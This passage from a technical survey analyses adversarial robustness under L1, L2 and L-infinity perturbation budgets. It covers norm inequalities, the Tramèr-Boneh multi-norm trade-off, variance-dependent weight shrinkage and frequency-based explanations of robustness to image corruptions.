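which gives $\|v\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|v\|_2$ and $\|v\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|v\|_\infty$, with equality when all entries have the same magnitude. A perturbation that moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ has an L2 length of $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$ and an L1 size of $d\varepsilon$. Write $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_\infty$ for the L1 and L-infinity budgets. Neither ball contains the other when

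$$\varepsilon_\infty < \varepsilon_1 < d\,\varepsilon_\infty .$$

*Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) analyzes only the case where neither norm's robustness guarantee implies the other's.

Budgets used in practice usually fall in this range. *S2O* (2026), for example, evaluates image classifiers on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values, with budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity, 1.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. The L2 budget is 48 times the L-infinity budget, and the L1 budget is about 380 times as large. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74 and an L1 length of 96, so none of the three balls contains another. With the paper's second set of budgets, 2/255, 0.5 and 12, the largest L-infinity perturbation has an L2 length of only 0.43. The L2 ball therefore contains the L-infinity ball, and a model that withstands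 the L2 attack also withstands the L-infinity attack. Robustness to the L1 attack can still conflict with robustness to either of the other two.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses these conversions to extend a result for L2 budgets to L1 and L-infinity budgets, which reduces the budget by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$. On CIFAR-10, protection against an L2 budget of 1.5 also covers L-infinity budgets up to 6.9/255, but it covers L1 budgets only up to 1.5, an eighth of the L1 budget of 12 in use.

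### Sparse and dense weights under two attacks

Consider two linear models with 10,000 features, whose weight vectors both have L2 norm 1. The sparse model has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1, and the dense model has all weights equal to 0.01. Their L1 norms are 1 and 100, and their L-infinity norms are 1 and 0.01. An L2 adversary can shift both models' scores equally far. An L-infinity adversary with a budget of 0.05 can shift the sparse model's score by 0.05 and the dense model's by 5, while an L1 adversary with a budget of 1 can shift them by 1 and 0.01. If both models classify an input with a margin of 0.5, the L-infinity adversary can flip only the dense model's prediction, and the L1 adversary only the sparse model's.

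L-infinity training tends to produce sparse weights, and L1 training caps the largest weight, so each can push the model towards a shape that suits the other attacker. A short inequality limits how far a model can escape this. Since no $|w_j|$ exceeds $\|w\|_\infty$,

$$\|w\|_2^2 = \sum_j |w_j|\,|w_j| \;\le\; \|w\|_\infty \sum_j |w_j| = \|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty .$$

Equality holds when all nonzero weights have the same magnitude, as in both examples. Multiplying by the two budgets gives

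$$\big(\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1\big)\big(\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty\big) \;\ge\; \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the product of the two worst shifts, so at a fixed L2 norm the larger shift is at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}\,\|w\|_2$. With $\varepsilon_1 = 1$, $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.05$ and an L2 norm of 1, this bound is about 0.224. A vector with 20 equal nonzero entries attains the bound, because its L1 norm is $\sqrt{20}$ and its L-infinity norm is $1/\sqrt{20}$. The number of equal nonzero entries that minimizes the larger shift is the ratio of the budgets, $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$, which is 20 here.

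However, the inequality does not account for how well the model separates the classes. Whether a prediction survives an attack also depends on the margin, which the L2 norm of the weights does not determine. If one feature always equals ten times the label, a weight of 0.1 on that feature gives every sample a margin of 1. The L-infinity adversary can then shift the score by only 0.005, and the L1 adversary by 0.1. The L1 and L-infinity norms of the weights are both small because a feature this strong needs little weight. The 20-feature compromise helps only if some set of 20 features together contains enough evidence about the label. If the evidence is in one feature, or spread thinly over all 10,000, the compromise discards much of it.

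### Penalties for several perturbation sets

An attacker who can choose either ball for each input has a worst shift of

$$\max\big(\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1,\; \varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty\big),$$

since the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over two sets is the larger of the two maxima. An attacker who may add an L-infinity perturbation and an L1 perturbation to the same input can choose each one separately, so the shifts add up to

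$$\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1 + \varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty .$$

Either expression can replace $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ in the earlier closed forms for regression and classification. Both are convex in $w$, so training remains a convex problem. The table compares the three weight vectors at $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon_1 = 1$.

| Nonzero weights | L-infinity shift | L1 shift | Attacker picks one | Attacker uses both |
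|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, equal to 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 20, each about 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.447 |
| 10,000, each 0.01 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 5.01 |

A third attacker may combine the two attacks, using a fraction $\beta$ of the L-infinity budget and $1-\beta$ of the L1 budget. The resulting shift is a weighted average of the two separate shifts, so it never exceeds the larger one. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this for linear classifiers in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

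These shifts are the same for every input, and a binary linear classifier is correct under attack exactly when its margin on the input exceeds the shift. It therefore classifies an input correctly under the weaker attack whenever it does so under the stronger one. This means that union accuracy, the accuracy against an attacker who picks the worse ball for each input, equals the lower of the two single-attack accuracies. For other models, union accuracy can be lower than both, because different attacks may succeed on different inputs.

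The mixed perturbations form the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein calculate the radius of the largest L2 ball inside this hull. When $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$ is a whole number, the radius is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$, the same quantity as in the bound above. In the example, a linear classifier that withstands both attacks at some input also withstands any L2 perturbation there of length up to 0.224. For a nonlinear classifier, the guarantee covers only the largest L2 ball inside the union of the two balls, with radius about 0.051. Its decision boundary can curve into the part of the hull outside both balls, which a flat boundary can't reach without crossing one of them.

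ReLU networks are linear within regions of the input space, so the stronger guarantee also applies to them wherever a region is large enough. Croce and Hein added a training penalty that pushes the region boundaries and the decision boundaries away from the training inputs, in L1 and L-infinity distance. They report the first networks with nontrivial provable robustness in every Lp norm with $p \ge 1$.

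### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh constructed a dataset on which no classifier, linear or not, can defend against both attacks. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $y\eta$, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$. Given $y$, all features are independent.

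With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, each weak feature has a mean of ±0.02 and is nearly useless alone. Their sum has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign predicts the label with 97.7% accuracy. Let $p_0$ also be 97.7%, so that the strong feature is equally informative.

An L-infinity budget of $2\eta = 0.04$ barely changes the strong feature, but it can move the sum of the weak features by 400 and reduce their accuracy to 2.3%. An L1 budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it moves the sum by at most 2, which leaves the accuracy of the weak features at 97.6%.

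Their theorem states that, at these two budgets, the error rates of any classifier under the two attacks average at least 50%. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs +1 achieves 50%. The proof uses two specific perturbations. The L-infinity adversary subtracts $2y\eta$ from every weak feature, so the weak features look as if they came from the other class. The L1 adversary reverses the sign of the strong feature and leaves the weak ones unchanged.

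A positive sample after the first attack has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. A negative sample after the second attack has the same distribution. Whether the classifier answers +1 or −1 on such an input, it is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same holds with the signs reversed. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore sum to exactly 1, and the worst-case accuracies cannot sum to more.

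This argument requires each budget to be large enough to reverse one whole group of features. If the L1 budget were below 1, the strong feature would keep its sign under either attack, and a classifier that used only this feature would have 97.7% accuracy against both. The argument also fails if some third feature predicts the label and neither budget can reverse it. It also requires independence, because the two attacked distributions must match completely. Without it, a classifier could use the relation between the groups to tell which one the adversary had changed.

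As $d$ grows, the $1/\sqrt{d}$ scaling keeps the combined evidence from the weak features constant but shrinks the L-infinity perturbation needed to reverse them. In L2, reversing them takes a perturbation of length $2\alpha$, however many there are. The theorem extends to other pairs of dual norms, but at $p = 2$ the two norms are the same, so there is no trade-off between them. Tramèr and Boneh hypothesize that current models rely on superficial patterns with similar properties, but they do not claim that such simple data make adversarial examples unavoidable in practice.

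On the same data, different budgets show how restricting a classifier to be linear limits its robustness. With an L-infinity budget of $1.5\eta$ and an L1 budget of 3, an attacker can combine two thirds of the first budget with one third of the second to erase all information about the label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against this mixed attack. Against a linear classifier, mixing is no stronger than using the full budget in one norm, so a linear classifier cannot exceed 50% against the union of the two balls either.

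A nonlinear classifier can have some robustness to both norms at once. Tramèr and Boneh's example adds three times the sign of the strong feature to $2/\sqrt{d}$ times the sum of the weak ones. Once the L1 adversary has flipped the sign, moving the strong feature further has no effect. They bound the error against the union at 35% for $d \ge 200$, but they assume the adversary uses 2 units of its budget on the flip, when just over 1 is enough. Putting the rest on a weak feature raises the error to about 37% at $d = 200$, and it falls towards 32% as $d$ grows. Their conclusion still holds, and the conflict between norms can be milder for nonlinear models than the linear analysis implies.

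### L2-trained interpolators under L-infinity attack

A mismatch between training and attack can also become worse as features are added to a regression model. Small L2 budgets select the minimum-L2-norm interpolator $\hat w$. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the L2 threshold up to which this holds. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the increase in this interpolator's root mean square error under an L-infinity attack by

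$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{test}}}{\bar\varepsilon} \times \big(\text{root of the L2 training loss at } \bar\varepsilon\big) = \sqrt{d}\;\varepsilon_{\text{test}}\,\|\hat w\|_2 .$$

The attack raises the error by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}\|\hat w\|_1$, and $\|\hat w\|_1$ is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\|\hat w\|_2$. With matching norms, the bound has no factor of $\sqrt{d}$. This factor has been used to explain the vulnerability of such models, but an upper bound alone cannot show that a model is vulnerable; $\|\hat w\|_1$ must also be close to $\sqrt{d}\,\|\hat w\|_2$.

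For independent Gaussian features and noiseless targets, the minimum-L2-norm interpolator is the projection of the true weights $w_0$ onto the $n$-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. Its L2 norm is about $\sqrt{n/d}\,\|w_0\|_2$. In earlier simulations by Ribeiro and Schön, its L1 norm was about $0.8\sqrt{n}\,\|w_0\|_2$, or $0.8\sqrt{d}$ times its L2 norm. They proved that the L1 norm stays close to its mean but only conjectured the mean's value. The constant 0.8 is plausible when $d$ is much larger than $n$, because the entries of the projection are then nearly Gaussian. It cannot be exact for all weights when $d$ is close to $n$, because projection then hardly changes a sparse $w_0$.

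With 100 samples and $\|w_0\|_2 = 1$, going from 1,000 to 10,000 features lowers the L2 norm of the weights from 0.32 to 0.10, while their L1 norm stays at about 8. Extra features therefore improve robustness to a fixed L2 budget but leave robustness to a fixed L-infinity budget unchanged. For the L-infinity error to grow, the features must also get smaller. If we divide the inputs by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep their typical L2 length constant, the weights grow by the same factor. Their L2 norm then stays at 10, while their L1 norm rises from about 250 to 800. If we instead divide by $\sqrt{\log d}$, which keeps the largest entry of a typical input roughly constant, the L1 norm grows only as $\sqrt{\log d}$.

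Their simplest example has a Gaussian target $y$ with variance 1 and $d$ features, each equal to $y/\sqrt{d}$ plus independent noise of variance $1/d$. Putting a weight of $1/\sqrt{d}$ on every feature gives a mean squared error of $1/d$, which approaches zero as $d$ grows. The L1 norm of these weights is $\sqrt{d}$, so the error under an L-infinity attack of size $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/d + \varepsilon^2 d$. At $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the attack raises the mean squared error from 0.0001 to more than 25. But a typical feature then has a magnitude of only 0.014, so the adversary can move it by more than three times its size. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real perturbations would stay at 0.05 while the features shrink.

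A minimum-L1-norm interpolator is at least as robust to L2 attacks as to L-infinity attacks of the same radius. An L2 attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can shift its predictions by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is no larger than the $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ shift an L-infinity attack can cause. This advantage disappears when the L2 radius is $\sqrt{d}$ times the L-infinity radius, because $\sqrt{d}\|w\|_2 \geq \|w\|_1$.

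### Networks trained against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. For each image, their joint training used whichever attack produced the higher loss. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack used in training | No attack | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
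| L-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Worse of the two | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Joint training did about five points worse against L-infinity attacks and four points worse against L1 attacks than training for each alone, so the two goals conflict, but only mildly. The L1-trained network is also far more robust to L-infinity attacks than an ordinary one, even at an L-infinity budget six times the largest whose attacks all fit within its L1 budget. This is consistent with the linear analysis, because the inequality for the two norms restricts a model only once little slack remains. In the earlier four-sample regression, L1 training changed the weights from (3, 0.3) to (2.5, 0.3), which lowered both norms.

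In each row, union accuracy is close to the lower of the two single-attack accuracies, as in a linear classifier. Mixing the two attacks lowered the jointly trained network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, close to the linear prediction of no change. When Tramèr and Boneh instead mixed L-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts of the image, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. The linear argument does not apply to that mixture because the effect of a rotation on the score depends on the image.

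On the MNIST digits, joint training did worse. With budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, union accuracy was 52.4%, whereas separately trained networks each reached at least 71.8% against the attack they were trained on. Part of the drop in accuracy had a nonlinear cause. The first layer of the L-infinity-trained network had learned thresholds that block changes below 0.3 to dark pixels. Below a threshold the gradient is zero, so it gives gradient-based attacks no information about which pixels to change. Against L1 perturbations, this network's accuracy was 66.9% under a gradient-based attack but only 15.0% under a gradient-free one. The jointly trained network had also learned such thresholds.

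Recent methods have improved the compromise between norms. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) routes each input to one or more of several expert networks and reports union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. It reached 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier multi-norm defences, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, against 37.52% and 35.84%. Accuracy also rose on clean images and under each attack, so the earlier defences could still be improved in one norm without a loss in another. *S2O* adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an existing multi-norm method and claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both sets of perturbation budgets it tests. Both papers compare multi-norm defences with each other, which does not measure how much robustness a network loses by defending against all the norms at once.

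*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured conflicts among 21 attacks by further training a CIFAR-10 network that was already robust to L-infinity attacks. Training against Lp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change an image's appearance rather than add norm-bounded noise. However, training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce Lp robustness. Training against a pixel attack even reduced robustness to that same attack, which a conflict between norms cannot explain. The paper suggests that the starting parameters were far from a stable region for optimization. Some apparent trade-offs in networks may therefore come from the training procedure.

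*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) is more directly relevant to the linear analysis. Training a linear model against L1 attacks can leave many weights tied at the largest magnitude, so an L1 adversary loses little by spreading its perturbation over them. Training against L-infinity attacks tends to concentrate influence in fewer features, so spreading the perturbation should weaken the attack more. The study limited how far an L1 attack could change any single input value and looked for limits that preserved at least 95% of the attack's successes.

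Under the APGD-L1 attack, an L1-trained network met the criterion with a limit of 32/255, and a multi-norm network met it with a limit of 64/255. Two L-infinity-trained networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, met it with no limit. This order agrees with the linear prediction. Under SLIDE, the L1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh designed, the same two networks met the criterion at limits of 64/255 and 4/255. The result for L-infinity training therefore depends on the attack, and the networks also differed in architecture, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

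## Which input directions stay sensitive

The dual norm of the weights gives the largest change in the score that a perturbation of a given size can cause. A particular shift $v$ of the input changes the score by $w \cdot v$, which can be much smaller and is zero if $v$ is perpendicular to $w$. Adversarial training lowers the maximum, but it can leave the response to some shifts almost as large as before.

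If $u_1, \dots, u_d$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

$$\sum_k (w \cdot u_k)^2 = \|w\|_2^2 .$$

L2 training therefore reduces the total squared sensitivity, and the data determine how much of the reduction falls on each direction.

### Shrinkage by variance

For Gaussian data, the expected adversarial loss depends only on the root mean square residual $\sigma$ and the dual norm $N = \|w\|_*$, as derived earlier. Setting its derivative to zero gives

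$$\Sigma\,(w_0 - w) = \tau g, \qquad \tau = \varepsilon\sigma\,\frac{c\,\sigma + \varepsilon N}{\sigma + c\,\varepsilon N} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, $w_0$ the true weights, $c \approx 0.80$, and $g$ the gradient of the dual norm at $w$, or a subgradient at a corner. (The letter $\tau$ no longer refers to the noise in the targets.) The fraction lies between $c$ and $1/c$, so $\tau$ is always within 25% of $\varepsilon\sigma$. We cannot compute $\tau$ before solving the problem, since $\sigma$ and $N$ depend on the solution, but the equation already determines the solution's form.

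For an L2 budget, $g = w/\|w\|_2$. With $\lambda = \tau/\|w\|_2$, the solution is

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Sigma\, w_0 ,$$

the same form as in ridge regression. Take a direction that is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, so that the inputs' variation along it is uncorrelated with their variation in all perpendicular directions. If the variance along it is $s$, training keeps the fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the true weight in that direction.

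For an L-infinity budget, the gradient of the L1 norm has entries $\pm 1$ wherever the weights are nonzero. If the features are uncorrelated and feature $j$ has variance $s_j$, then

$$|w_j| = \max\big(|w_{0j}| - \tau/s_j,\; 0\big) ,$$

with the sign of the true weight. A feature drops out when $s_j|w_{0j}|$, the size of its covariance with the target, is at most $\tau$. This is the large-sample version of the earlier zero-weight condition.

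An L1 budget puts a cap $m$ on the absolute weights, so $|w_j| = \min(|w_{0j}|, m)$. The cap satisfies

$$\sum_j s_j\big(|w_{0j}| - |w_j|\big) = \tau .$$

Suppose three uncorrelated features have true weights of 1 and variances of 10, 1 and 0.1, and let $\lambda = \tau = 0.5$.

| Variance of the feature | Weight after L2 training | After L-infinity training | After L1 training |
|---|---|---|---|
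| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.95 |

If the noise in the targets has variance 1, these solutions correspond to budgets of about 0.57 in L2, 0.45 in L-infinity and 0.53 in L1. The features have standard deviations of 3.2, 1 and 0.32, so the L-infinity adversary can move the last feature by more than one standard deviation but the first by only about 0.14 of one.

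L2 training lowers the largest response to a unit L2 shift by 32%, from 1.73 to 1.17, but lowers the response to a shift in the high-variance feature by only 5%. L1 training does not favour high variance in this way, because the cap depends on the size of a weight. If the true weight of the low-variance feature were 3, L1 training with the same $\tau$ would reduce it to 0.97, the same as the other two weights.

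Even without an adversary, the least-squares weight in a direction of variance $s$ has a random error proportional to $1/\sqrt{ns}$ when fitted on $n$ samples. In the example, the error is ten times as large for the feature with variance 0.1 as for the one with variance 10. Ordinary training can therefore produce large, accidental weights in low-variance directions, and L2 and L-infinity adversarial training shrink these weights the most.

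### Rescaling and rotating the inputs

Suppose we record the feature with variance 0.1 in smaller units, so that its values are ten times as large. Its variance becomes 10 and its true weight becomes 0.1. With $\lambda$ and $\tau$ unchanged, L2 training now keeps 95% of the weight instead of 17%, and L-infinity training keeps half of it instead of none. The data contain the same information, but, as Moayeri and colleagues observe, multiplying a feature by a large number effectively lowers the adversary's budget for it.

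Shrinkage is uniform if the adversary may move further in directions where the data vary more. When the budget limits $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$, the squared dual norm is $w^\top \Sigma\, w$ and the solution is $w_0/(1+\lambda)$, so the weights in all directions shrink by the same factor. The uneven shrinkage that favors high-variance directions therefore comes from a budget that ignores how much the data vary in each direction.

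Rotating the inputs can change the L-infinity result, as in the earlier four-sample example, but not the L2 result, because a rotation maps the L2 ball onto itself. Suppose the sum of two neighbouring pixels, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, has variance 10, and their difference, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, has variance 0.1. The sum represents their shared brightness and the difference represents fine detail. Both scaled quantities have a true weight of 1, which is equivalent to a weight of $\sqrt{2}$ on the first pixel and 0 on the second.

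| Budget, with $\lambda$ or $\tau$ = 0.5 | Pixel weights | Response to the sum | Response to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.79, 0.56) | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| L-infinity on the sum and difference | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.95 | 0 |
| L-infinity on the pixels | (1.32, 0) | 0.93 | 0.93 |

L2 training spreads the weight over both pixels, much as a blur would. L-infinity training on the pixels keeps the weight on one pixel and so preserves the fine detail. The L-infinity result depends on the true weights, and if only the difference between the pixels predicted the target, both weights would be set to zero. The L2 formula gives a general rule about fine and coarse patterns, but L-infinity training on pixels does not follow one.

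### From worst-case to natural noise

Natural noise does not look for the worst direction. Let $\delta$ be noise with mean zero and covariance matrix $C$, independent of the input and the target. The residual becomes $r - w \cdot \delta$, and the expected squared error increases by

$$\mathbb{E}\,(w \cdot \delta)^2 = w^\top C\, w ,$$

because the cross term averages to zero. This formula holds for any linear model, with or without Gaussian data. The table gives the increase for noise of variance 1 in one feature at a time, using the weights from the three-variance example.

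| Noise added to the feature with variance | Ordinary training | L2 | L-infinity | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Extra error on clean inputs | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

L2 and L-infinity training nearly eliminate the error added by noise in the low-variance feature, but hardly reduce the error added by noise in the high-variance feature. Both also raise the clean error, so under noise in the high-variance feature, the L2-trained model has a larger total excess error than the ordinary model (1.11 against 1), even though the noise adds slightly less error.

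Adversarial training can make a linear model more sensitive to a shift that changes several features in fixed proportions. Raising the first feature by 1 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the ordinary model's score unchanged because the two effects cancel. The same shift raises the L2-trained model's score by 0.29 because adversarial training has shrunk the second weight more than the first.

### Image corruptions

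An image is a sum of waves, with low spatial frequencies forming broad areas of light and colour and high frequencies forming edges and fine texture. If image statistics are the same at every position, waves of different frequencies are approximately uncorrelated, so each frequency behaves like a separate direction in the L2 formula. Natural images vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones, so L2 training should make a linear model much less sensitive to high-frequency noise while preserving most of its sensitivity to low-frequency changes.

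*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tested this pattern in neural networks by comparing an ordinary and an adversarially trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies relative to natural images, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over severities, and the drop relative to each network's accuracy on clean images.

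| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Loss, ordinary | Loss, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 87.3 | – | – |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 42.0 | 18.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 23.5 | 5.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 6.3 | 14.6 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to high-frequency corruptions and reduces it for low-frequency ones. The accuracies support this, but the drops from clean to corrupted accuracy show that much of the reduction comes from lower accuracy on clean images. Fog is the only one of the 15 corruptions that lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy more than the ordinary network's. Under the contrast corruption, the adversarially trained network trails the ordinary one by less than it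 does on clean images. But they also cite earlier measurements by Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. That gap is too large to attribute to a drop in clean accuracy like the one in the table.

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy in newer models. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports clean accuracies of 82% to 94% for networks trained against L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.4% for its reference networks without adversarial training. For an L2 budget of 0.5, some robust networks match the reference. Comparisons of accuracy under corruption should therefore also report clean accuracy.

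Adversarial training raised the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 77% to 81%, but it worsened the mean corruption error from 100 to 108. This measure averages the ratio of each error to the ordinary network's error, so it gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. For example, the error under brightness changes rose from 5% to 13%, which more than doubled the ratio, though the error on clean images rose by almost as much.

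Yin and colleagues also added noise of a fixed L2 norm, restricted to chosen frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better than the ordinary one under high-frequency noise, as the formula predicts. In the lowest band, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half the adversarially trained network's. This is weaker evidence than it seems that adversarial training increases low-frequency sensitivity, because the ordinary network's error rate is already less than a third of the other's on clean images.

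A network trained with a low-pass filter in front, and without an adversary, shows the effect of relying on low frequencies more directly. Its accuracy was higher than the ordinary network's under Gaussian blur (89%) but lower under fog (82%) and reduced contrast (69%). Compared with its accuracy on clean images, it dropped 10 points under fog and 23 under reduced contrast, and both drops were larger than the ordinary network's.

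### Blur, contrast and fog are not independent noise

The noise results fit the linear account best because additive noise is close to what the formula assumes. Blur removes part of the image. If it erases the feature with variance 0.1 in the earlier example, squared error rises by 0.1 for the ordinary model, by 0.03 for the L2-trained model and not at all for the L-infinity-trained model. This agrees with the smaller accuracy losses under Gaussian blur. But the ordinary linear model still has the lowest total error after the blur, because blurring only weakens a signal that adversarial training has already weakened. The linear account therefore does not explain why the adversarially trained network became more accurate than the ordinary one on blurred images.

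Contrast reduction moves every pixel towards the image's average brightness by the same proportion. If a linear classifier has no constant term and its weights sum to zero, this multiplies every score by the same positive number, so low contrast alone changes no prediction. The networks' losses of 14 and 10 points must therefore depend on something this model lacks, such as thresholds that weak signals no longer reach.

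The clearest failure is with fog. Yin and colleagues generated random noise with the same typical strength as fog at each frequency and added it to the training images. If fog were independent, zero-mean noise with the same covariance, a linear model trained this way would minimize the expected squared error under fog. Their network became more robust to low-frequency perturbations, but its accuracy on foggy images fell from 96% to 91% at the lowest severity and from 74% to 46% at the highest.

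Noise that matches fog's strength at each frequency does not reproduce how fog brightens a scene, lowers its contrast and forms connected patterns. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) says the failure occurs because the noise destroys the statistics of natural images. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because so much of the content of natural images is at low frequencies.

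More recent studies test parts of this explanation on models without adversarial training. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) added noise of equal energy to different frequency bands. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where the models were most sensitive, as $w^\top C\,w$ predicts when $w$ is large in those bands. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that fog sharply reduced the accuracy of networks that rely heavily on low frequencies to recognize textures, while Gaussian blur had little effect. Removing low-frequency components from the images improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%.

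Pushing a network towards low frequencies has less consistent effects. The low-frequency training in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) lowered accuracy by 1.9 points under fog and 1.2 under contrast changes, compared with 0.6 on clean images. These drops are small but in the predicted direction. Gaussian noise gives conflicting results. In 2019, adding it to the training images reduced the Wide ResNet's accuracy in fog from 90% to 72%. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), adding noise to patches of the training images raised accuracy by about two points under both fog and contrast changes. That model learned its representation without labels, which may matter, but the result shows that noise training doesn't always reduce accuracy under fog.

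Noise training also does not reliably help against blur, although both mainly affect high frequencies. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial" for training on ordinary noise and blur. It reports that fine-tuning vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on noise gave almost no improvement on blurred images, and fine-tuning on blur gave almost none on noisy images. In a linear model, by contrast, noise training shrinks the weights at high frequencies, which should also reduce the effect of removing those frequencies.

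### The frequencies of the worst perturbation

The worst-case adversarial perturbation also shows which directions a linear model is sensitive to. Under an L2 budget, this perturbation is proportional to $w$, so it has the same frequency spectrum as the weights, up to scale. In the three-variance example, it has equal power in all three directions after ordinary training. After L2 adversarial training, it has about 33 times as much power in the high-variance direction as in the low-variance one. Under an L-infinity budget, the worst perturbation is $\varepsilon$ times the signs of the weights, so its spectrum doesn't reflect their magnitudes.

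The prediction that perturbations move to lower frequencies has held up better than the predictions about fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues found that the ordinary network's perturbations were spread across all frequencies, while the adversarially trained network's were concentrated at low frequencies, as natural images are. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also reports less high-frequency content in perturbations of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network than in those of a standard one.

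Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested which frequencies of a perturbation are harmful. They made images that combined some frequencies from an adversarial example with the remaining frequencies from the original image. The middle and high frequencies of the adversarial example were harmful to a standard ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies were harmful to one trained with an L-infinity adversary.

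Adversarially trained networks also use less of the fine detail in clean images. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, gave networks images with only part of their frequency content. As they restored higher frequencies, the accuracy of a normally trained network on clean images kept improving, but that of an adversarially trained network soon levelled off. They treat this as a defect and report equal or better robustness after adding a module that extracts information from high-frequency features. The minimizer of the linear adversarial loss cannot be improved this way, because its weights already minimize that loss. The networks' low-frequency bias may therefore go further than robustness requires.

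A low-frequency bias does not by itself make a model robust. In the linear case, robustness to L2 perturbations depends on the margin and $\|w\|_2$, whatever the frequencies of the weights. The weights (1.17, 0, 0) allow the same worst-case shift as the L2-trained weights (0.95, 0.67, 0.17). *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this distinction in networks whose internal representations had been aligned with recordings of human brain activity, which makes the networks more robust. Across these networks and their controls, robustness increased with the share of perturbation power at very low frequencies (rank correlation 0.87) and in a middle band that humans use to recognize objects (0.98). It decreased with the share in a high-frequency band (−0.81).

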